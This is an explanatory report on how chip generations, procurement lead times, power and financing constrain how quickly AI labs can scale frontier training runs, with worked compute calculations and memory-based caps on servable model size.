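# How Chip Generations, Procurement and Power Limit Sudden Jumps in AI Training

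## What a frontier training run needs

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Over weeks or months of training, the developer repeatedly runs text, code or images through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. For a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its day, this arithmetic occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips at once.

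These chips, known as accelerators or AI chips, include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. They come in generations, each a family of chips that share one design. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and the H100, part of its Hopper generation, in 2022. The Blackwell generation came next. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, reported that Nvidia had recently started shipping the generation after Blackwell, called Rubin.

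Chips, and the buildings and electricity they need, take time to supply, which matters for competition between AI companies ("labs") or between states. A lab or state is *racing* when it puts speed before the caution it would otherwise take, for instance by cutting short a model's testing because a rival may be about to pull ahead. How tempting this is depends partly on how much larger a model the rival could train, and how soon.

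### Training compute

The size of a training run is its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. One operation is a FLOP, and a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the standard formula, which EU law needs because some duties begin at a threshold of training compute:

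training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs.

Take GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI did not publish the details, but rumors put the run at 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. An A100 performs about 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and three months is about 7.8 million seconds. With 22,500 chips and 40% utilization:

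22,500 × (0.3 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure for GPT-4, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch also relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and training duration. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a category whose 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction. The example therefore illustrates the arithmetic well but is less reliable as an estimate for GPT-4 itself.

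Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens requires 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A planned run is feasible if the lab's hardware can supply at least that much compute, as calculated with the first formula.

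Neither formula measures capability. Labs keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, which is called *algorithmic progress*, so a lab can pull ahead without new chips.

### Ways to a larger run

Every factor in the formula is a way to make a run larger. The table applies each of them to the GPT-4 example.

| Change | Effect | New chip generation needed? |
|---|---|---|
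| 100,000 A100s instead of 22,500 | 4.4 times, to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No, but more chips, space and power |
| 22,500 H100s instead of A100s, same precision | 3.3 times, to 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| The same H100s, with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | A further 2 times, to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Usually, since the chip needs circuits for the format |
| Six months instead of three | 2 times, to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
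| 50% utilization instead of 40% | 1.25 times, to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| Twice the share of the chips a lab already holds | 2 times, to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |

The leading AI supercomputers have gained performance about equally from more chips and better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems from 2019 to early 2025. In the leading ones, the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6 times a year. The largest system by chip count had 27,648 Nvidia V100s in January 2019, and the largest in March 2025 had 200,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s.

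Chip speed improves in steps, which an annual average hides. A chip's speed is fixed when its design is finished, and the next improvement comes with the next release. The new design also takes time to spread. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the H100 accounted for more than half of total installed performance only by July 2024, about two years after its introduction.

The split is different for training runs, which can also grow by lasting longer. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and only 27% to better chips. By that estimate, nearly three quarters of the growth did not strictly require a new chip generation. These shares are a poor guide to future growth because runs can't keep getting longer. GPT-4 took about three months to train, and Epoch AI estimated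 that GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model from early 2025, took 90 to 165 days. A lab that doubled that length again would end up with a model built on methods it chose a year earlier. Higher utilization can't add much either, since even a run at 100% utilization would gain only a factor of 2.5 over one at 40%.

Labs can also gain speed by lowering numerical precision, but only a few times. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further reductions. Both Epoch and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A lab that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore records roughly twice as many FLOP from the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less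 precise. Part of any apparent jump between chip generations comes from this change in precision.

A training run can use chips in more than one building. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as explaining that the model needed more compute than any one cluster (a group of linked chips) could offer, so OpenAI trained it across several. This makes the engineering harder, but it means a run can be larger than the largest single site could support.

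### The installed stock and the part used for one run

Using a larger share of the chips already held, the last row of the table, is the hardest to see from outside. Estimating its size means separating the *installed stock*, all the accelerators already sold and usable, from the small part used for any one run. Both are usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

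Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of them were running by then if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if they take six. The delay is uncertain and has been changing. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it reported weeks.

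OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It rented nearly all of them from cloud companies. In 2025, roughly half of its compute went to research and development and half to inference, which means running finished models for users.

Even within research and development, the final training runs that produce released models use a minority of the compute. OpenAI reportedly spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for well under half of the $5 billion. The rest paid for small-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research. Epoch AI later found the same pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when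 they prepared to go public.

By the formula, all of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, running for three months at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 250 times the GPT-4 example and more than ten times the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch's list in 2025. No lab would do this, because it would have to cut off its users and stop the experiments that make a large run worth attempting. The chips are also spread across many sites. But a lab could shift some of its chips to a training run, and such *reallocation* requires no purchase, construction or shipment that an outsider might notice.

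In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta alone had enough chips for 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month, according to calculations by Lee (2025) in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

Acquiring the chips for a frontier run also costs far more than using them for that run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run consumed only about $40 million in wear and electricity. An organization without the hardware cannot train such a model for the smaller sum unless somebody rents it the chips.

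### From a design to a first run

When reallocation is not enough, a lab needs new capacity, and that comes through a long chain:

1. **Design.** Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei draws up the chip.
2. **Wafer.** A factory prints the circuits onto discs of silicon. For nearly all leading AI chips the factory belongs to TSMC, in Taiwan, and the most advanced printing machines come only from ASML, in the Netherlands.
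3. **Memory and packaging.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that holds the model beside the processor. TSMC joins processor and memory in one package.
4. **Rack.** Manufacturers mount the packages on boards and the boards in cabinets. One rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation links 72 packages.
5. **Building.** A data center operator supplies the shell, the cooling and the network.
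6. **Power.** A utility, or a plant on the site, delivers the electricity.
7. **First run.** Engineers connect the racks, find the faulty parts and start training.

The steps overlap, and a company can start building a data center long before its chips exist. Each step has its own lead time, the delay between deciding to obtain something and being able to use it. A training run has to wait for the slowest step, and which step is slowest changes over time. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. But finished chips can't be used until there is power to run them. The computers in the rumored GPT-4 cluster drew about 20 megawatts. According to Pilz and colleagues, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with its 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion.

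### Three possibilities and how to test them

This chain might affect a race in several ways, one of which is by setting a *common pace*. If every lab depends on the same few factories, none can add compute much faster than the factories expand production, and a lab that skips its safety tests gains little because its next batch of chips arrives no sooner. If labs do share a common pace, the leading labs' compute should grow at the same rate as total chip production, and the gaps between those labs should stay stable. Several years in which one lab's compute grew faster than the industry's would count against this idea.

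The evidence so far suggests that leading labs' computing power does not grow at the same pace as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and that the five best-supplied labs together probably used less than half of what was running. This left them room to grow by taking a larger share, but they can't do so indefinitely. In Epoch's example, two labs that hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, after which their growth would depend on production. Labs' compute may therefore grow at the same pace as the world's total in the late 2020s, even though it did not in 2025.

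*Predictable jumps* are a separate question, because labs could differ widely in scale and still grow on a schedule that outsiders can predict. On such a schedule, a new chip generation would ship, data centers would install it, and much larger training runs would follow some months later. Governments and rivals would then have warning, which might calm a race or lead them to time one around the expected jump. If jumps are predictable, forecasts based on chip roadmaps, orders and construction should match the size and timing of later runs. Large runs without new hardware would be evidence against this, as would deliveries with no larger run afterward. Suggestive evidence is common but unreliable. In 2026, Epoch AI saw hints that growth in newly sold capacity was slowing and thought this might reflect a lull between chip generations, but the slowdown was not statistically significant.

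The chain may also contain *control points*, steps where a few actors could stop or slow the flow. TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers are the obvious candidates. But a step with few suppliers is a control point only if refusing supply works. The target's compute should fall visibly short, and the shortfall should outlast its attempts to find another supplier, smuggle chips or rely on those it already has. If the target keeps training comparable models, the control has failed. A lab racing its rivals can also exploit these bottlenecks by buying up scarce memory or packaging in advance. The sign of that would be rivals' deliveries shrinking as one buyer's contracts grow.

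These possibilities can all be true at once, and they affect each other. A government needs warning to act at a control point, so predictable jumps help it. Reallocation makes jumps harder to predict and to control, because the chips are already in place and their new use doesn't appear in any chip orders.

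## Economic models of waiting and building

A lab that wants the largest possible training run by a certain date can start now on the chips it can get, or wait for better chips and train for less time. If it wants more capacity than anyone can supply today, it also has to wait for construction. Epoch AI has published a model of each kind of waiting. If the models are right, a lab can't get far ahead of its rivals by training for longer, and very large projects slow down any lab that attempts them.

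### How long a run should last

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a lab with a fixed budget and a deadline, T. The lab buys all its chips at a starting time, S, and trains on them until the deadline. If H(S) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time S, then

compute per dollar = (T − S) × H(S)

Suppose H grows at a steady rate g, so that H(S) = H₀e^(gS). Starting slightly later makes the chips better by the fraction g × delay, and makes the run shorter by the fraction delay ÷ (T − S). Waiting therefore pays as long as g is larger than 1/(T − S), and stops paying when the two are equal. In calculus terms, the derivative of compute per dollar with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

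T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run depends only on how fast things improve, so labs with deadlines in 2030 and 2035 should start at different times but train for the same amount of time.

Earlier work at Epoch found that computing speed per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. That makes g = ln 2 ÷ 2.46 ≈ 0.281 a year, so the best run lasts 1/0.281 ≈ 3.6 years. A lab with five years to its deadline would do better to wait about 17 months before buying anything, but it would gain only 7% more compute.

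No lab trains for anywhere near 3.6 years, partly because algorithms improve and budgets grow along with chips. A lab largely commits to its training methods at the start of a run, so algorithmic progress is another reason to start later, as are growing budgets. These improvements multiply one another, so their growth rates add up and the optimal run gets shorter.

| What improves while the lab waits | g per year | Best length |
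|---|---|---|
| Hardware (2022 estimates) | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms (2022) | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets (2022) | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets (2022) | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms (Epoch's 2025 update) | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| The same, with algorithms improving 6 times a year (calculation) | 2.09 | 5.7 months |
| The same, with algorithms improving 10 times a year (calculation) | 2.60 | 4.6 months |

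In its 2025 update, Epoch AI assumed that hardware gets 1.35 times better per dollar each year and that algorithms get 3 times better. These rates give g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40 and a result of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Algorithmic progress accounts for almost four fifths of g, so the result now depends much more on algorithms than on chips.

Algorithmic progress is also the hardest input to measure. The 2022 rate came from image recognition, where researchers had found a 44-fold gain over seven years. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates between about 3 and 4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about 6 times. In a cruder check, they looked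 for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The median gain was about 10 times a year, but individual cases ranged from 2 to 400, and they called the method quite unreliable. The 5.7-month figure therefore deserves more weight than the 4.6-month one.

Recent statements and data from the labs suggest that the older, lower rates are out of date. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that in OpenAI's published data, pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. However, loss also falls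 when a lab uses more compute, so this acceleration can't be used directly as a new value of g in the formula.

Algorithms also may not improve at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers that nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains were much smaller for small models. If progress comes mainly from a few large changes, a lab can't count on its methods being 3 or 6 times better a year from now, and the case for waiting is weaker than it would be if progress were steady.

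Labs lose little by getting the length of a training run somewhat wrong. At the 2025 rates, a run of six or twelve months achieves about 94% as much compute, adjusted for better methods, as a run of the best length. A three-month run achieves 67%, or 84% if algorithms improve sixfold a year. A lab that fears a rival's release can therefore train for three or four months without giving up very much.

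### Chips that arrive in steps

Hardware also improves in discrete generations rather than along a smooth curve. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and expected it to change the best length of a training run by only a few months. A change of that size hardly mattered when the best length was 3.6 years, but it matters more when the whole run lasts less than nine months.

The step version needs only simple algebra. Suppose a lab has T months until its deadline. It can fill its data center with chips today, or fill it with the same number of chips that are k times faster after w months. Counting in months of work by today's chips, it gets T if it starts now and k(T − w) if it waits. Waiting wins when k(T − w) is greater than T, which means

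w < T(1 − 1/k)

With chips twice as fast (k = 2) and a deadline twelve months away, the cutoff is 12 × (1 − 1/2) = 6 months.

| New chips usable after | Compute if the lab starts now | Compute if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 18 |
| 5 months | 12 | 14 |
| 6 months | 12 | 12 |
| 7 months | 12 | 10 |
| 9 months | 12 | 6 |

The wait ends when the new chips are running in the lab's data center, which can be months after their launch. In the example, a lab that expects its chips in five months but gets them in seven would have done better not to wait. If the lab is short of money rather than space or power, k has to be the improvement per dollar, which is smaller than the improvement per chip because new chips cost more. If performance per dollar grows 1.35 times a year, chips two years newer are about 1.8 times better per dollar, and the cutoff falls to 5.4 months.

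Racing makes waiting for new chips less attractive. Suppose a lab wants to finish a training run within three months because it expects a rival's model by then. It should wait for chips that are twice as fast only if they will be running within six weeks. Otherwise it should use the chips it has and leave the new generation for a later run.

The steps also affect when runs begin. If hardware improved smoothly, labs with different deadlines would start on different dates. With discrete generations, better hardware is never a reason to wait until a date between releases. A lab should start either immediately or when the new chips arrive, so labs that receive them at the same time have reason to start together. This would make jumps in scale easier to predict. Labs would also benefit from early delivery. In the example, a lab that gets its chips after three months ends up with 18 units of compute,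 while a rival that gets the same chips after six months ends up with 12.

Algorithmic progress makes this pattern less distinct, because methods keep improving between chip releases. If training efficiency triples each year, the cutoff in the example moves from 6 months to about 9.5, which leaves the lab about 11 weeks to train. This calculation multiplies the compute available after waiting by the gain in efficiency.

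### Starting on old chips and adding new ones

Real labs seldom have to choose between starting now and waiting, because they can start on old chips and add new ones during the run. In the example with a six-month wait, the old chips work for all twelve months and contribute 12 units, and the new ones work for the last six and contribute another 12. The total is 24, twice what the lab would get from using either set alone. The lab has to pay for both sets, but it usually owns or rents the old chips already. It can also use the new ones for other work after the run, so it doesn't have to justify their whole cost with a single model.

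A lab can technically change chips during a training run by saving the model's parameters and the state of the training process, then resuming on the new hardware. Sevilla and colleagues found that a growing budget is then no longer a reason to wait, because the lab can start now and spend new money on chips as it comes in. Without algorithmic progress, the best run length returns to 3.6 years. But the lab can't replace its training methods mid-run as easily as its chips. In a case added to the analysis in May 2026, which combines better hardware, better algorithms, growing budgets and swapped chips, the best length is 10.2 months. With the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms, and budgets that triple each year, the same equation gives about 6.6 months (calculation).

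If a lab can instead rent any number of chips for any length of time, it should wait until just before its deadline and then train briefly on an enormous number of them. This version of the model allows the most sudden jump, since rivals would see nothing until the run was nearly over. Sevilla and colleagues mostly set this version aside. It works only if the run needs a small fraction of the chips available for rent, which is rarely true of the largest runs. Engineers also can't split training efficiently over an unlimited number of chips.

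### The model and actual training runs

In 2023, a student project mentored by Epoch researchers tested the model on past training runs. It started with 746 runs but had enough information for only 95, mainly because the duration of the others was unknown. The longest of the 95 took six months. This ruled out the project's strictest version of the limit, which combined hardware, algorithms and budgets to give 5.4 months, but did not rule out any of the looser versions.

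The decisions behind those runs fit the model much less well. If labs trade run length against chip quality, runs on better chips should tend to be shorter. The project found no such relationship, except in 2016, for which it had four runs. On average, runs used chips released 2.54 years earlier and got about half the computing speed per dollar of the best available hardware. People connected with EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, told the project that hardware and software progress was too hard to predict for researchers to plan around.

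Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated the objection that labs don't plan this way. They argued that labs don't need to, because the largest training run in any given quarter will come from whichever lab happened to start closest to the best time. If so, the largest runs should fit the economic model better than the rest. The project found that runs above 10²⁰ FLOP used chips that were even older, at three years on average. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because GPT-4 used roughly 200,000 times as much compute as that threshold. A lab that gets the first shipments of each new chip may behave differently from the typical developer in the data.

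The project was over 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and 85% confident that it would not do so in future, but it still considered the upper limits plausible. Epoch later conceded part of this, saying that developers mostly weigh how much an AI model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. But Epoch still expected a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. These positions are compatible because the formula gives a reasonable upper limit on run length, even though it is a poor guide to when a particular lab will start.

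The ceiling matters because labs have been moving toward it. In a sample of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, the typical frontier run would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit is 5.7 months, the trend would have reached it about 14 months sooner, around March 2026 (calculation). Once longer runs stop helping, a lab that wants to keep increasing training compute at the same pace needs more chips for each run and eventually has to build.

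### Lead times for larger projects

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that building would soon slow down. It said investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, but nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch expected investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting products earned, and then decide about the next one. Larger projects take longer to complete, so the wait before each decision would grow.

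Epoch's table shows how the lead time grows with the size of the investment.

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expanding an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
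| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks at a time, sometimes with only hours of notice. Developers who need tens of thousands usually have to buy them, which can take months. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. A new chip factory takes about three years to build, judging by TSMC's plant in Arizona, plus time for permits and preparation. Some projects are much faster than these examples, such as xAI's Colossus supercomputer, which took 122 days.

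Epoch used this table to derive a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. This roughly matches the table's full range, where spending rises tenfold four times, from $30 million to $300 billion, and lead time rises by 4.5 years. But the increase from $3 billion to $30 billion adds a year at most, while the increase from $30 billion to $300 billion adds more than two years because it requires new chip factories.

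The longest lead time in the table, in the last row, limits the industry as a whole much more than it limits any one lab. No lab has to build its own factory for leading-edge chips. TSMC decides when to build one based on orders from all its customers, and a lab can meanwhile take a larger share of existing output.

### From 2030 to 2035

Epoch applied its rule to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. It assumed growth of 2.2 times a year, because OpenAI had spent about $6 billion on compute in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, and growing that much at this rate takes a little over five years, so Epoch's baseline for a trillion-dollar cluster is around 2030. With lengthening lead times, Epoch forecast around 2035.

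The rule alone would move the date only to about 2032, because a 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold increases and each adds one year. Epoch says the delay reaches five years because the extra waits accumulate. It didn't show its calculation, but one simple reconstruction reproduces its date. Suppose OpenAI grows in steps of 2.2 times, each of which would originally have taken a year, and starts each step only after finishing the previous one. A step of 2.2 times is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about 0.34 years longer than the one before. The extra waits are 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years, which add up to 5.1 years. By then OpenAI's compute is worth about $770 billion.

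The size of the delay therefore depends on whether labs wait for one project to finish before starting the next. If they order the next data center while the last one is still under construction, the waits overlap and most of the accumulated delay disappears.

The forecast is also sensitive to the lead-time rule, which Epoch stated inconsistently. The forecast adds a year of lead time for each tenfold increase, but Epoch wrote in its closing caveats that lead times might increase "by 4 months instead of 8 months." The table below shows what each figure implies under the same reconstruction.

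| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster, single delay | Trillion-dollar cluster, accumulating delays |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2032 | 2035 |
| 8 months | 2031 | 2033 |
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |

All these dates concern the total value of a lab's compute. Epoch expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold each year for another one or two years regardless, because labs could give them a larger share of their chips.

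### What the labs spent afterward

By late 2026 the labs were spending much more than the forecast implied. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026) that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. The power capacity OpenAI has disclosed for its data centers roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 1.9 gigawatts.

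Epoch intended its figure of 2.2 times a year as the pace before any slowdown. Under the reconstruction above, the first step should have taken 1.34 years instead of one, so growth should have been only about 1.8 times a year. Both labs grew far faster than that.

Part of the explanation is that investors committed money before seeing results. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of a $50 billion construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and another $15.2 billion for five data centers, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. They were confident partly because Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are sold, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google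 gave similar support to the data centers. But lenders also supplied the remaining $4.5 billion of chip debt without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

The same program shows that labs can wait for several data centers at once. The five data centers belong to different projects with several developers, each of which already had a site and access to power. Anthropic didn't have to wait for the first to be finished before committing to the second. Revenue also arrived sooner than Epoch's argument required, since a lab earns money from existing models while the next data center is under construction. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, long before most of the new capacity could have been running.

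Labs also found compute with short lead times on a larger scale than in Epoch's table, which includes renting only up to $30 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for its stock market listing, that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic named it as the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

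This weakens the idea that lead times keep every lab at the same pace. A lab with enough money can skip much of the wait by outbidding other users for chips that are already installed. The industry as a whole can't do this, because short-term rental only moves existing chips from one user to another. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than spending at either lab.

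Spending figures overstate the growth in compute when prices rise. If the $5 billion of short-term compute is part of You's estimate of nearly $10 billion, then Anthropic bought about half of its compute that quarter at a premium, and its computing power grew less than its spending. One good year also doesn't refute a forecast for 2035. Much of the capacity that labs used in 2026 came from decisions made in 2024 and 2025, and the longest lead times in Epoch's table apply to investments larger than any lab had completed. Labs are now planning investments on that scale. Anthropic's filing lists about $895.4 billion of spending commitments, most of them for compute and infrastructure. Even spread over many years, that is well within the range where Epoch expected the industry to need new chip factories.

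## Calculations from chip specifications: how large a usable model can be

In the economic models, a new chip generation provides more computing speed for the same money. A new generation can also change how large a model a lab can offer to its users. In training, a lab can make up for older chips by using more of them, because no user is waiting for an answer. Older chips are a poor substitute when serving a large model, because the model produces its answer one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it.

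### Why memory limits serving

To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, a stored record of the text each user has sent and received, from HBM. Many users share each reading of the parameters, which keeps the cost down but doesn't make the reading faster. Reiner Pope, who worked on Google's TPUs and now runs the chip startup MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reading a chip's entire HBM takes about 20 milliseconds on many chip generations, and about 15 on Nvidia's Rubin.

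Chips can share this work by each reading part of the model, but then they have to exchange results quickly. Most large models are now *mixtures of experts*, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Such a model has far more total parameters than *active* parameters, those used for any given token. When the experts are on different chips, any chip may need to send data to any other. That works well inside a scale-up system, a group of closely linked chips such as one of Nvidia's racks, but Pope said the network between racks is about eight times slower. In his summary, the cost of computation limits a model's active parameters, and the size of the scale-up system limits its total parameters.

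A lab can run a model too large for a single rack by building a pipeline, with the model's early layers on one rack and later layers on the next. This greatly reduces the data that has to cross between racks. But each token must pass through the racks in turn, so every extra rack slows the answer.

### One case in full

Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst, estimated these limits in 2026 using public chip specifications and, where those were missing, his own guesses about future hardware. He had no access to any lab's internal figures.

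Nesov's calculation for Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system with 72 chip packages in a rack, starts with 14 terabytes (TB) of HBM, which takes 24 milliseconds to read in full. The specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* give almost the same figures, 13.4 TB and 23 milliseconds. He assumed that parameters fill half of the memory and KV caches the other half.

He targeted 80 tokens a second for each user. He also assumed *speculative decoding*, in which the system drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the pass can take up to 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds.

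Suppose the model spans N racks and a full read of one rack's memory takes t milliseconds. Reading the parameters takes t/2 on each rack, or N × t/2 in total. The caches take only t/2 in total, because each rack reads the caches of just the requests it is working on at that moment, which are one in N. So

time per pass = (N + 1) × t/2

With t = 24, two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so the limit is two racks. Half of their combined memory is just under 14 TB. A parameter stored in 4 bits takes half a byte, so the largest model that fits has about 27 trillion parameters.

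This cap depends heavily on the required speed. At 60 tokens a second, three racks would be fast enough and the cap would rise to 41 trillion, while at 100 tokens a second, only one rack would be fast enough and the cap would fall to 14 trillion (calculation). Without speculative decoding, even one rack would miss the original target. Nesov left out delays from networking and computation, and expected a real system at this limit to reach perhaps 60 tokens a second instead of 80.

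### Where the steps fall

The same method gives a cap for each generation. Nesov assumed that labs need about a year after a system's release to install enough of it to serve all their users.

| Nvidia system | HBM per system | Full read | Most systems in a pipeline | Largest model, 4-bit | Usable at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-chip server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion | 2023 |
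| H200, 8-chip server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 2024 |
| GB200 rack (Blackwell) | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion | 2025 |
| GB300 rack (Blackwell) | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion | 2026 |
| Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion | 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra, in the larger Kyber rack | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion | 2028 |
| Feynman, eight linked racks | 590–740 TB | 14–16 ms | 3–4 | 1,700–2,900 trillion | 2029–2030 |

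The largest step by far is the twentyfold rise from the H100 to the GB200. Most of it came from the switch to whole racks, which increased the number of packages in one scale-up system ninefold, from 8 to 72, while memory per package grew 2.4 times. Pope described this switch as a product decision that faced no substantial technical barrier, so Nvidia could apparently have taken much of this step sooner.

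The later steps are three- to fivefold, and more memory doesn't always help. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it at the same speed, so reading all of it takes longer and the cap falls. Rubin has no more memory than the GB300 but reads it almost three times as fast, which allows a pipeline of four racks.

Early measurements suggest that Rubin's advantage does grow when users want faster answers. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, compared CoreWeave's results from a pre-production Rubin rack with their own results for Blackwell. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens as the GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many at around 200. The test model had only 671 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about the caps.

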